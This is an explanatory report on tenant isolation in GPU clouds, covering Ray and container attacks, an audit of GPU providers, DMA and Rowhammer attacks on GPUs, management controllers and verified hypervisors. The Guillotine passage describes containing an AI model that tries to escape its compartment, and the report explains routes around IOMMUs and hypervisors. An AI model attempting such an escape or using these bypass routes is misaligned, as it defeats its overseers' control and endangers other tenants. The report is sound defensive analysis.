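A different group ran the second wave, which Oligo found in November 2025 and which may have begun as early as September 2024. These attackers mainly wanted computing power and looked for clusters with NVIDIA's A100 GPUs. Once inside, they used Ray's own scheduler to start their programs on every machine. They left part of each cluster's capacity free so that the owner was less likely to notice. Several criminal groups competed for the same machines and shut down one another's mining programs, as well as some of the owners' work.

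Lumelsky and Elbaz also report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. That figure includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or compromised.

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a newer code-injection bug in Ray to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. Nobody regards this one as a design choice. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to fix it or stop using Ray.

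A mining program submitted as a Ray job looks much like any other Ray job at the kernel level. A hypervisor can keep the miner away from other customers' virtual machines, but the owner still loses the computing time. Isolation helps least against this kind of theft because the attackers are already on the machine they want to use.

Even verifying Ray might not have prevented the first two waves. A specification that followed the maintainers' intentions would let anyone on the network submit a job, so Ray could meet it perfectly and still run the attackers' programs. The attacks worked because users' networks didn't meet an assumption Ray relied on, much as a kernel proof can fail on a machine whose hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumes.

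### Escapes from containers

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects a container to the GPU driver and does part of this work outside the container, with full privileges on the host. Wiz found a serious flaw in the toolkit in 2024 and another in 2025, either of which could let a malicious container image escape to the host. Edera cites the 2024 flaw as evidence that the design itself is risky. Some GPU clouds sell the service of running any image a customer supplies, so an attacker wouldn't need to trick them into running a malicious one.

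A correct kernel would not have prevented these escapes. The toolkit is a separate program to which the operator has given full privileges, so the kernel is behaving correctly when it carries out the toolkit's requests.

How much an attacker gains by escaping a container depends on where the container was running. If several customers' containers share the operating system of a physical machine, an escape exposes all of them. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, the attacker takes over only the one that contains their own work. Nanos and colleagues used the 2025 flaw to escape from containers at several providers, and they were still inside a virtual machine afterwards.

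This is strong evidence for putting a hypervisor beneath the containers, but weaker evidence for proving it correct, because an unproved one may have been enough. The proof would matter if the attackers then sent the hypervisor malformed requests, which they can do freely once they control a virtual machine.

Fixing one container escape doesn't keep a host safe for long. The auditors found a provider running an outdated version of Docker, the widely used container software, with a 2026 flaw that could also give a malicious container full control of its host. A hypervisor also limits the damage from later escapes, whichever program causes them.

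Nanos and colleagues also list breakouts from virtual machines among their results. These could be the most relevant cases, but the one escape they explain in detail stopped at the virtual machine. Without knowing what failed in the others, we can't tell whether a proof would have prevented them. The fault could have been in the core of the hypervisor, in the virtual devices around it or in a setting.

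The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, combined weaknesses in applications, orchestration and the kernel. A proved kernel might have removed the kernel weakness and left the others open.

### An audit of GPU clouds

Nanos and colleagues did the broadest published study of these weaknesses for SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that rates GPU clouds. Between April and July 2026 they tested 32 clusters at 25 providers extensively, and many other providers more lightly. They worked mostly with a paying customer's access, and interviewed providers and customers about parts of the design that a customer can't see.

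They compared the installed software with the oldest versions that have no known serious flaws and checked how the provider had configured the cluster. When something looked weak, they used AI models to help build a demonstration from public descriptions of the flaw, some of them more than three years old. They found no new vulnerabilities. Before publishing, they notified the providers and either verified each fix or received written confirmation of it.

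The most serious case was at a provider that had put several customers on shared Kubernetes machines. It used vCluster, which gives each customer what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster, but it had ignored the vCluster developers' advice to give each customer separate machines as well. Much of the software was over two years out of date. The provider hadn't properly set the rules that block network traffic between customers, and the agent that starts containers on each machine was reachable from the internet.

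The auditors identified three possible ways to get another tenant's credentials and run code in its environment. They built a working demonstration of one in an afternoon and used it against a second account of their own.

One of the other tenants was a company that sold access to open models. An attacker could have read its customers' prompts and perhaps changed the answers. Some coding agents run whatever commands a model returns, so an altered answer could let the attacker run commands on the computer of someone who had never rented a GPU.

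Separate virtual machines would have helped against an attacker who broke out of a container on a shared machine, but they wouldn't have secured the exposed agents or added the missing network rules. The provider fixed the problem mainly by updating vCluster and following its developers' recommendations.

Other failures were in the network. InfiniBand, a fast network that connects GPU servers, uses keys to divide machines into partitions and to protect the network's settings. One provider had created a partition for its customer but left the default partition active, and the auditors could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. On another provider's cluster, the auditors' four servers couldn't contact one another over InfiniBand, yet they could see 80 machines on the network. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its preparations,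 so its paying customers may have received better-configured clusters.

Seeing a machine's name is much less serious than reading its memory, but an attacker can use the name to find a target, and the partition should have kept tenants on these clusters apart. A hypervisor can't compensate for a missing InfiniBand key, because the network equipment enforces the partitions.

A proved kernel also could not have helped a provider that ran one monitoring system for all its customers. Each customer's dashboard should have displayed only that customer's servers, but the system behind it held a key that could read everyone's records. The auditors used the key to retrieve data about banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data included GPU use, project names and the number of requests to each model. The monitoring system had already collected the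 data in one place and provided a key to all of it, so no program had to break out of its compartment.

The auditors also found management networks open to tenants, and at least one server whose network card a tenant could control. Either can let an attacker bypass the hypervisor.

The audit covers a sample of 25 providers and does not measure how often attacks occur. Nanos and colleagues seldom say how many of the providers had a particular problem, and SemiAnalysis sells research about the market it was testing. An outdated version number is weaker evidence than a demonstrated attack. Microsoft's Azure, for example, passed the version checks on some components but failed the one on its NVIDIA driver, and the failed check alone doesn't show that anyone could have broken in.

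The working demonstrations show that companies whose main business is renting out GPUs can leave well-known vulnerabilities open for years. Few of the providers had an automated way to track security bulletins, and most updated their software monthly or less often.

### What the public cases leave out

Published incidents over-represent attacks that are easy to detect. Mining programs slow down the owner's jobs and add to the bill. A poisoned package reaches thousands of people, any of whom may examine it. For example, PyPI received its first complaint about the March version of LiteLLM after 79 minutes. Theft of model weights is harder to notice, because someone who copies them over a permitted connection leaves the originals in place. A laboratory that does discover the theft may not announce it.

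Attacks on hypervisors may be especially hard to detect. A working exploit is valuable, and a well-funded attacker has good reason to save it for a few important targets and remove the traces afterwards. The public cases therefore can't show whether such attacks are rare or common. They do show that attackers who want credentials or computing power have had easier ways to get them. None of these cases involves a confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's weights, so they are a poor guide to what the most capable attackers would do.

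The comparison below assumes a complete proof and a separate virtual machine for each tenant. In cases where both answers are no, the proof would have made no difference.

| Case | What failed | Entry prevented? | Damage limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch model loading (2025) | Framework | No | Yes, if the user opens the file in an otherwise empty virtual machine |
| vLLM, Triton and related engines (2025) | Serving engine | No | For other tenants, but not for the server's own weights |
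| LiteLLM packages (March and October 2026) | Release process and stored credentials | No | Slightly; stolen keys work from anywhere |
| Exposed Ray clusters (2024 and 2025) | Orchestration on an open network | No | For other tenants, but not for the owner of the cluster |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit (2024 and 2025) | Container set-up software | No | Yes, to one virtual machine |
| Shared Kubernetes machines (2026 audit) | Orchestration settings and old software | No | Partly; some routes did not depend on a shared machine |
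| InfiniBand partitions (2026 audit) | Network keys | No | No |
| Shared monitoring key (2026 audit) | Access control | No | No |
| Virtual-machine breakouts (2026 audit) | Unclear | Possibly | Possibly |
| Hugging Face intrusion (2026) | Application, orchestration and kernel | One step, possibly | Possibly |

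## Can drivers, network cards and management controllers get round a proved kernel?

A network card or GPU can use direct memory access (DMA) to overwrite a proved kernel without running any code on the processor. Kernel proofs describe what the processor does, so they don't cover a device's own reads and writes to memory. An IOMMU can confine the device if the hypervisor sets it up correctly and the device's traffic passes through it. A baseboard management controller (BMC) is harder to confine because it can restart the server and replace the software that the proof describes.

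### How a device reaches memory

Suppose a network card is waiting for data. Its driver, the program that operates it, sets aside a buffer in memory and writes the buffer's address and length to the card's control registers. When the data arrives, the card copies it straight into the buffer. It then sends an interrupt signal, which makes the processor pause its current work and run the driver to collect the data.

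The card copies data without involving the processor, so the processor's page tables, which keep programs out of one another's memory, don't restrict it. If a faulty driver gives the card an address inside the kernel, the card overwrites the kernel. Hostile firmware on the card could choose such an address without the driver's help. In Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*, Harold Byun calls drivers the "lowest-quality software parts" of most operating systems. Byun runs BlueRock, which develops the NOVA hypervisor.

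An IOMMU sits between the devices and memory. Each request carries an identifier for the device that sent it, which the IOMMU uses to find a table of the addresses that the device may use and their real locations in memory. The IOMMU blocks requests for any address that isn't in the table. A hypervisor can therefore assign a GPU to a virtual machine along with a table that contains only that virtual machine's memory. The guest's driver can then send the GPU any address, and the GPU still cannot reach the memory of the hypervisor or another tenant.

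The hypervisor must be the only software that can change these tables, and it must keep them in memory that no guest or device can write to. It must also cover every device. *Making the NOVA Microhypervisor fit for thousands of Devices and Interrupts* (Steinberg, 2026) counts 451 PCIe devices and ten IOMMUs on one large Intel server. (PCIe is the current version of PCI.) The hypervisor must control interrupts in a similar way, because a hostile device could otherwise send interrupts that belong to another device.

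Even correct settings can be unsafe for a moment while the hypervisor changes them. On recent Arm servers, the entry that describes a device is 512 bits long. The processor can't write that much in one step, so the IOMMU may read a half-finished entry. According to Steinberg, who wrote NOVA, the hypervisor avoids this by filling in the settings while the entry is still invalid. It then makes sure the settings are visible to the IOMMU and clears any older copy the IOMMU has cached. It makes the entry valid only after these steps. To take the device away, NOVA makes the entry invalid before it changes anything else.

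The IOMMU also caches recent translations. If a hypervisor moves a page of memory from one tenant to another without clearing the cache, the first tenant's GPU may still be able to write to the page. A proof that models only the processor's page tables would cover neither problem.

### Where the GPU driver runs

When containers run directly on a server's main operating system, the GPU driver is part of the kernel they share. It can change any of the kernel's data, so a bug in the driver is a kernel bug. A proof that the rest of the kernel is correct would no longer guarantee anything once an administrator loaded an unverified driver.

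With passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU and restricts the GPU's DMA to that machine's memory. The driver runs in the guest's kernel instead of the host's, so an attacker who exploits it gains control of the guest. A tenant who rents the whole virtual machine already has that control. The host and the other tenants stay safe as long as the IOMMU confines the GPU, but any model weights in the guest are exposed.

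This arrangement is simplest when each virtual machine has whole GPUs to itself. If several virtual machines share a GPU, the provider usually has to run some of the vendor's software on the host to divide it, and bugs in that software could again affect everyone.

Verifying the driver would remove the problem at its source, but would require a formal description of the GPU. Trustworthy Systems' *Formalisation of Device Interfaces* describes a method for producing such descriptions. The researchers are trying it on I2C and SPI controllers, which connect chips over a few wires and are much simpler than a GPU.

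### Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

Three attacks published in April 2026 show how much depends on the driver. They use Rowhammer to change bits in the GPU's own memory. In each, the attacker starts with an ordinary program that has permission to use the GPU and tries to reach the rest of the computer.

When enabled, the IOMMU stops two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but it is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that GDDRHammer, unlike GeForge, does not give the attacker administrator control of the computer. However, Andrew Kwong, who co-wrote the GDDRHammer paper, says that the attack can read and write all of the processor's memory, "resulting in complete compromise of the machine". Both accounts may be right, because an attacker who can rewrite all of memory could take over the machine,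 even if that last step was not demonstrated.

The third attack, GPUBreach, worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let a GPU write to the memory that its driver uses to communicate with it. The researchers told The Hacker News (2026) that they corrupted data in this memory and triggered bugs in NVIDIA's driver. Because the driver ran in the operating system's kernel, this gave them control of the whole computer. They also extracted secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and reduced the accuracy of AI models. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes the driver flaw as previously unknown.

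The IOMMU worked as designed in GPUBreach. It controls which memory a device can reach but doesn't check whether the data written there is safe, so the driver has to check everything the device can change. If the GPU had been passed through to a virtual machine, the same driver bugs should have given the attacker control of only the guest's kernel. GPUBreach is therefore a good argument for keeping GPU drivers out of the host, whether or not the hypervisor is verified.

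The other main barrier was error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one changed bit and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it after the same Toronto group published an earlier attack, GPUHammer, in 2025. It could slow AI work by up to 10%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Error correction stopped both GPUHammer and GPUBreach.

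In August 2026 the group published GPUThor, which defeated error correction on four of NVIDIA's workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that an ordinary GPU program on any of the four cards could take control of the host. On one card, the researchers could also force a reset every two hours, ending every job running on the GPU.

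The hardware detected 387 errors that it couldn't repair, and it "repaired" two others to the wrong value without any warning. An error of the second kind could silently change a model's weights. These two were random, though, and an attacker who wanted to give a model a particular hidden behaviour would need much finer control.

The risk to large AI clusters is less clear, because most of their GPUs use a different type of memory, HBM. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA saw no changed bits on the HBM2e devices it tested, and The Next Web writes that the researchers found none on HBM either. But The Next Web also cites a report saying that, according to the paper, an attacker might still take over a host through an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses HBM and the same class of error correction. NVIDIA hadn't confirmed or denied this.

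Others have judged the danger to be modest. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "partially effective" and describes attacks of this type as largely theoretical. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 reward, which heise online compares with rewards of up to $43,000 for some serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

When tenants take turns on the same GPU, an attacker could change another tenant's data inside the GPU's memory without sending anything through the main processor or the IOMMU, so a hypervisor on that processor can do little to stop it. GPUThor advises providers not to share a physical GPU between tenants who don't trust one another, and says that a complete fix requires new hardware.

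### Direct transfers between devices

An IOMMU can block only the traffic that reaches it, and AI clusters gain much of their speed by keeping traffic away from the processor. GPUs and network cards often connect to the same PCIe switch, so a GPU can send its gradients to the network card through that switch, which is called a peer-to-peer transfer. If the switch delivers the data directly, the IOMMU never checks it.

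A PCIe feature called Access Control Services can force the switch to send this traffic up to the IOMMU first. The detour slows the transfer, so operators of bare-metal clusters often turn the feature off. A hostile GPU could then reach the network card beside it without any check. This may be acceptable when one tenant has the whole server, but not when the two devices belong to different tenants. Linux groups devices that could reach each other unchecked, and an operator must normally assign the whole group to the same virtual machine.

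Another feature, Address Translation Services, lets a device request translations from the IOMMU and store them. The device can then mark later requests as already translated, which allows fast direct transfers while the IOMMU stays on. But the hardware accepts that mark without looking up the address again, so a device with hostile firmware could use it to reach memory that its table doesn't map. A hypervisor should therefore enable the feature only for devices whose firmware the operator has reason to trust.

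Hedgehog sells software that divides a data centre's network between tenants. Hedgehog's *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* argues that virtual machines can't safely isolate tenants in GPU clusters, because they "need the IOMMU disabled for GPU performance". It gives no measurements to support this.

Ordinary passthrough needs the IOMMU. The driver in a virtual machine uses addresses that are valid only inside that machine, and the IOMMU translates them into physical addresses. Without that translation, the GPU would read and write the wrong memory. Linux normally blocks passthrough without an IOMMU and labels the option that overrides this as unsafe. Operators can keep direct transfers fast with the IOMMU on by configuring the switches and translation features for each tenant's devices.

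The claim is closer to the truth on bare metal. The operating system there already uses real addresses, so devices can work without translation. Some operators turn the IOMMU off, or set it to pass addresses through unchanged, to avoid slowing transfers between GPUs and network cards. But these servers have no hypervisor, so this is weak evidence about whether a proved hypervisor could confine a GPU.

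NVIDIA's security advice also contradicts Hedgehog. CyberInsider reports that after GPUThor, NVIDIA recommended that administrators enable the host's IOMMU isolation and check that it works. Hedgehog is right, though, that a separate network boundary can limit the damage when isolation on the server fails.

### Management controllers

An attacker who takes over a BMC gets the tools that administrators use to repair a server that won't start, including one that loads an operating system from a remote file. The attacker could start a different hypervisor or change the firmware that runs before the proved hypervisor. Neither attack requires a mistake in the proved code, because the theorem applies only while that code runs on a machine that meets its assumptions. Ordinary network defences offer little protection once an attacker has compromised a BMC, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

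In March 2025 Eclypsium, a firmware security vendor, disclosed a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, which several server manufacturers use in their BMCs. The flaw let an attacker bypass the login check and take control of the BMC without a password. It received the highest possible severity score.

CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to the US list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, based on evidence that attackers were using it. The entry in NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 16 July as the deadline for action. The flaw was the first in a baseboard management controller (BMC) to be listed, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. The listing shows that attackers target BMCs, but not that they have reached an AI cluster this way.

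A separate management network keeps tenants and outsiders away from the BMC's network port, although the SemiAnalysis auditors found such networks open to tenants in 2026. Software on a server can also reach that server's own BMC through the Redfish Host Interface, which Censys links to the AMI flaw. A bare-metal tenant with administrator rights may be able to use this connection without going through the management network. A hypervisor can hide the connection from its guests.

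Signed firmware is another common defence. The BMC installs an update only if it carries the manufacturer's signature, which should stop an intruder from leaving altered firmware for the next tenant. In 2025 the security company Binarly reported two ways to bypass this check on Supermicro servers, one of which defeated a fix Supermicro had released earlier that year. The attacker needed administrator access to the BMC first, but could then install firmware that would survive reinstalling the operating system. Even a perfect signature check wouldn't have prevented attacks through the AMI flaw, which was in the manufacturer's own code.

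### Network cards and separate hardware

Some providers move device control onto a dedicated card, which can enforce the rules that separate tenants even if a tenant controls the server's operating system. But the card's firmware then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker who controls the card may be able to read or redirect unencrypted traffic.

The arrangement can also fail when the firmware has no flaws. NVIDIA's BlueField cards trust the server's administrator by default, so a bare-metal tenant might change the network rules meant to contain that tenant. A provider can prevent this by locking the card against the host, which is far easier than fixing a firmware flaw. The provider also has to check the card before the next tenant arrives.

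A hardware root of trust addresses a different problem by showing what software started on the machine. The operator trusts this component to check or record the software that loads after it. *NOVA* (Steinberg, 2026) describes a measured launch on Intel processors, in which the processor records a fingerprint of the hypervisor in a security chip. A remote computer can check a signed copy of the fingerprint before it sends any secrets. This check, a form of attestation, doesn't require trust in the firmware that ran earlier. But some firmware keeps running after the hypervisor starts, and Steinberg says that hostile firmware still requires other defences.

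*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running the hypervisor on separate hardware from the AI model. The assumed attacker is the model itself, trying to escape from its compartment. The server would have some processor cores for the model's software and others for the hypervisor, each group with its own memory and caches. The model's cores would have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in a page table could not expose that memory. The hypervisor's cores could pause the model, inspect its memory or cut off its power.

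The model's software couldn't operate a GPU or network card directly either. It would have to write a request to shared memory, and a hypervisor core would examine the request before carrying it out. Mickens and colleagues want this hypervisor to be formally verified, and they cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible. If the hypervisor failed one of its own checks while running, it would restart with the model cut off from the outside world.

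Guillotine would also reduce the risk of timing leaks, because the model and the hypervisor wouldn't share caches. But GPUs and network cards would be operated from the hypervisor's side. GPU drivers are far larger than seL4, so the proved hypervisor could rely on a lot of unproved code. The hypervisor would also need an IOMMU or a similar barrier to protect itself from a hostile GPU. Examining every request would be hard to combine with the direct transfers that make training fast. The design also requires processors that nobody yet sells.

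### BlueRock's NOVA

NOVA's developers want to verify a hypervisor that can run on large servers with many processor cores and devices. In June 2026, BlueRock announced that NOVA could limit each device on AMD servers to particular pages of memory and block any other request, and that this feature was on by default. BlueRock presents it as protection for tenants who share AI infrastructure.

The announcement stresses formal verification but doesn't claim that anyone has proved the new AMD code correct. Steinberg's conference slides from earlier in 2026 suggest that nobody had. They say that the public specifications and proofs concentrate on code shared by all processor types, whereas the code for AMD's IOMMU is specific to AMD. They also list verifying memory spaces and the interaction with address-translation hardware as future work.

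Other documents also describe NOVA as unfinished. *Specifying and Verifying the NOVA Microhypervisor in Concurrent Separation Logic*, a January 2026 talk by the verification team, reported "current progress". Steinberg's introduction to the code, *NOVA Microhypervisor*, warns that it is "experimental and not feature complete", and Help Net Security still described the project as experimental after the June release. Yet NOVA's project page says that a BlueRock product built on NOVA has a "formally verified" trusted computing base. A buyer should ask which operations the verification covers.

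By January 2024 the team had verified one of NOVA's system calls and several lower-level parts, according to *Towards Modular Specification and Verification of Concurrent Hypervisor-based Isolation* (2024). That proof assumed that all processor cores see changes to memory in the same order, which real processors don't guarantee. The developers have since published their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check the team's progress. Like the Nitro proof, the NOVA proof relies on a correct compiler and accurate hardware models, as Giarrusso noted in an earlier talk.

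### When a hypervisor proof survives a hostile device

A hypervisor's isolation theorem can hold against a hostile GPU or network card only if the proof covers the IOMMU, or the operator can justify trusting the unproved code that controls it. Existing proofs differ widely in whether and how they cover the IOMMU.

| System | How its proof treats devices |
|---|---|
| seL4 | Assumes that devices using DMA are absent or operate correctly |
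| SeKVM | Allows for devices under an attacker's control, with an IOMMU to restrict them |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Does not yet cover the management of PCI devices |
| NOVA | Unfinished; BlueRock has not claimed a proof of the new AMD device code |

SeKVM comes closest to what an AI cluster needs, because Li and colleagues designed its theorem for virtual machines that control devices directly. But it is a research system for Arm processors, and nobody has shown that it works with the direct transfers in a modern GPU server.

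The proof also depends on how the operator builds the server. Every path from a tenant's device to another tenant's memory must pass through the IOMMU, including paths through PCIe switches. Devices that can skip address translation need firmware that the operator trusts. The IOMMU must be active before a hostile device can use DMA, because the device could otherwise alter the hypervisor during startup. The hypervisor should leave the GPU driver in the guest, so that corrupted data from the GPU can't trigger bugs in the host.

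The BMC can replace the hypervisor, so the operator has to keep it out of the attacker's reach at all times, using network separation, sound firmware and checks between tenants.

Under these conditions, a hostile GPU could still misuse the data of the tenant whose workload it is running. It has to read that tenant's weights and prompts to run the workload, and it could return false results without violating the isolation theorem.

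## When does one strong layer matter if the others are weak?

One strong layer matters when attackers have to get through it to reach what they want. A thief who takes over a public serving engine already has the model's weights, so a proof of the hypervisor underneath does little to protect them. But an attacker in one tenant's virtual machine who wants a model that another tenant is training privately still has to cross the boundary between tenants, however buggy the software in the first machine is.

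### The sceptic's argument

The argument against proving a kernel starts from the premise that attackers who want weights or computing power take the easiest way in, whichever layer that goes through. *How to Think About Security Failures*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes defenders who build their walls thicker and higher while attackers go for the weak links. This is broadly right, although the easiest route depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency that already has a working hypervisor exploit may find using it easier than deceiving an employee.

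The next premise is that attackers have easier routes above and beside the kernel. The public cases support this, since attackers have come in through serving engines, poisoned packages and open schedulers, and a management controller can replace the hypervisor. The sceptic concludes that a proof of the kernel changes little.

That follows only if the easier routes give an attacker the same access. An attacker who breaks into a serving engine gets the weights in that virtual machine, but still needs another step to reach a neighboring one. An attacker who poisons a package or rents a virtual machine needs that step too. If the operator has closed the ways around the hypervisor, all of these attackers have to break through it.

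An attacker could skip the first tenant and attack the second tenant's serving engine directly if the second tenant has a public service, but a laboratory training an unreleased model may not have one. An attacker with a stolen orchestration password could also start a job inside the target's own virtual machine. The boundary's value in a given cluster therefore depends on whether the easy attacks have to cross it.

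In their audit of GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake can immediately expose one tenant's data to another. One example is separating tenants with virtual machines alone, which they consider less serious than relying on containers but still risky. Proving the hypervisor correct would make such a mistake less likely, but it would not add a second barrier.

### Alternative routes and successive steps

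Some invented figures show how much depends on the arrangement. They are not estimates for any real cluster.

Suppose a thief wants the weights in a virtual machine that serves a model. Flaws in the frameworks give a 20% chance of theft in a year, and flaws in the kernel give an independent 5% chance. The weights stay safe only if both routes fail, which has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, so the total chance of theft is 24%. A perfect kernel would reduce it to 20%.

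Suppose the thief wants another tenant's private model and has to break into a framework first, then escape from the virtual machine. The first step again has a 20% chance of success, and a thief who manages it has a 25% chance of escaping. The chance of completing both steps is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. If a proof cuts the chance of escape to 1%, the total falls to 0.2%.

The proof cuts the risk by a factor of 25, however weak the frameworks are. If weak frameworks gave the first step an 80% chance of success, the total risk would fall from 20% to 0.8%. Worse frameworks would make the proof more valuable, because more attackers would reach the hypervisor.

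A way around the hypervisor removes much of this benefit. Suppose an attacker who has broken into the framework also has an independent 5% chance of getting past the boundary through a device. Before the proof, the chance that at least one of the two routes works is 1 − (0.75 × 0.95), or about 29%. Multiplying by the 20% chance of breaking into the framework gives about 5.8% overall. With the proof, the overall chance is about 1.2%. Even a perfect hypervisor would leave a 1% chance, so after the proof the operator would gain far more by securing the devices.

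| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and kernel are alternative routes; the kernel becomes perfect | 24% | 20% |
| Framework breach, then escape; a proof cuts escape to 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| The same, with a 5% device bypass | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| The same, but attackers switch and the bypass rises to 15% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| A malicious tenant, who can skip the framework breach, with a 5% bypass | 29% | 6% |

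The 24% figure assumes that the framework and kernel routes succeed independently, but the same skilled group might be behind both. If kernel attacks succeeded only in years when a framework attack would have worked anyway, the total would be 20%, and a perfect kernel would not reduce it. If the two never succeeded in the same year, the total would be 25%. A perfect kernel therefore reduces the total by between zero and five percentage points.

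In the two-step example, the 25% has to apply to attackers who have already broken into the framework. They are probably more capable than most, so an average over all attackers would make the boundary look stronger than it is.

These calculations also assume that attackers don't react to the proof. The fourth row shows what happens if they put more effort into devices. In the first example, attackers who gave up on the kernel could work harder on the frameworks, and the chance of theft could rise back towards 24%. But changing routes takes time and different skills, and some attackers would give up or choose another victim.

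### An older argument for secure operating systems

Loscocco, Smalley and colleagues at the US National Security Agency (NSA) argued in *The Inevitability of Failure* (1998) that the lower layers should be secured first, because applications cannot protect themselves on an insecure operating system. They called any attempt to do so a "fortress built upon sand", a phrase they borrowed from an earlier paper.

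An application that controls access to data needs one part to decide whether to allow a request and another to enforce the decision. An attacker can defeat the check by altering either part, impersonating the part that decides, or reaching the data without going through the part that enforces. The application depends on the operating system to prevent all of these attacks. Good encryption hardware doesn't remove this dependence. A device that never reveals its keys may still decrypt a file for malware, because without help from the operating system it can't identify which program sent the request.

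A secure operating system doesn't by itself make its applications secure. Loscocco and colleagues also write that such a system "would be insufficient without application-specific security built upon it". They give the example of an online shop that needs a digital signature on every transaction. The operating system can protect the program that signs, but the shop's own software has to create the right transaction. Likewise, a correct kernel can't detect when a request that an AI framework is allowed to make is helping a thief.

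A secure operating system can confine a program to its own compartment, so that its faults do no damage elsewhere. How useful this is depends on what the operator puts in the compartment. If it holds the serving engine, the weights and an outside connection, confinement doesn't protect the owner of the weights, because a compromised engine can still send them out, though it does protect everyone else.

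An operator can make the isolation proof matter to the owner of the weights by putting the serving engine in one virtual machine and the outside connection in another, with a checker between them. Loscocco and colleagues describe such an "assured pipeline", in which the operating system forces data to pass through a checking program and prevents anyone from tampering with that program. A thief who took over the engine would then also have to get the weights past the checker. The owner would still depend on the checker to recognise stolen data, which no isolation theorem covers.

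According to the 1998 paper, a secure operating system needs more than correct code. It needs a security policy that ordinary users and programs can't change, and a way for users to be sure they are dealing with the genuine program. It also needs evidence that these features work, which the paper calls "the ultimate missing link". Formal verification can provide that evidence, but someone still has to write a good policy.

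Loscocco and Smalley's *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* describes how the NSA went on to add controls of this kind to Linux. Linux therefore has much of the policy machinery called for in the 1998 paper, but there is no proof that the kernel enforcing it is correct, and an attacker who takes control of the kernel can switch the policy off.

### What a verified microkernel would do for Linux's worst flaws

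Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, tried to measure how much a different operating-system design would help. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities listed as critical in late 2017, with severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. They imagined an operating system built on seL4 that could do everything Linux does, but whose file system, network software and device drivers would each run as a separate program with few privileges.

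The researchers imagined this system running a bug-free application that needed network access, file storage and a display. For each vulnerability, they asked what an attacker could still do to the application, assuming the worst possible effect. Two of them classified each case independently, and the third settled any disagreement. Three cases had too little information to classify, which left 112.

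| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the microkernel structure alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is also verified | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but some data still exposed or open to change | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A verified microkernel design would have eliminated 40% of the vulnerabilities and brought 96% below the critical level. The proof accounts for only 11 of the 40 percentage points. Those vulnerabilities were in code for tasks that a kernel has to do itself, such as managing page tables. Most of the benefit came from moving other code out of the kernel.

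One of the unaffected cases was in a phone's touchscreen driver, which needed a connection that an attacker could also use to rewrite the phone's startup firmware and take control before the kernel started. A baseboard management controller (BMC) creates the same problem on a server.

Heiser and his co-authors have an interest in seL4's success, and they classified all the vulnerabilities themselves. In a 2018 post on his blog microkerneldude, *microkernels really do improve security*, Heiser concludes that security "is only achievable with a (verified) microkernel design". A study of 112 vulnerabilities in one operating system can't establish that. But the paper lists the classification of every case, so a critic can check each one.

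Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the 11 points they credit to verification. They acknowledge that their application is a best case because, unlike most existing applications, it protects itself against faulty system services. The sample also represents GPU servers poorly. Nearly two-thirds of the vulnerabilities have identifiers from 2016 or 2017, and two of the four that the paper explains in detail concern phones or similar devices.

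The result doesn't directly apply to an AI cluster, which would probably run ordinary Linux in a virtual machine on top of the verified kernel. The file system, network software and GPU driver would still share one Linux kernel, so for applications in that virtual machine, the verified kernel underneath would eliminate none of the 40%.

The study probably understates the benefit to the other virtual machines. A correct hypervisor should contain nearly any flaw in a guest's kernel, regardless of its row in the table. The main exceptions are flaws that let the attacker reach firmware or a device outside the hypervisor's control.

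Heiser describes LionsOS, a real system that is closer to the imaginary one. It is an open-source operating system for embedded devices that runs on seL4 and consists of small, separate programs. One of its Ethernet drivers has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same hardware. LionsOS can also run a Linux driver in its own virtual machine, with an IOMMU to restrict the device.

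The parts of a LionsOS system and the connections between them stay fixed once developers configure it. That suits a payment terminal better than a cluster whose jobs change all day. PyTorch and NVIDIA's driver are also written for Linux or another large operating system. Giving the GPU driver its own virtual machine would protect unrelated services from it, but the driver would still control the GPU that holds the model weights.

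### Does AI bug finding make a proof more valuable?

AI models have made it much cheaper to search for flaws in unproved code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests with one of Anthropic's models. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. In FreeBSD, the model found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gave an outsider full control of some file servers without a password.

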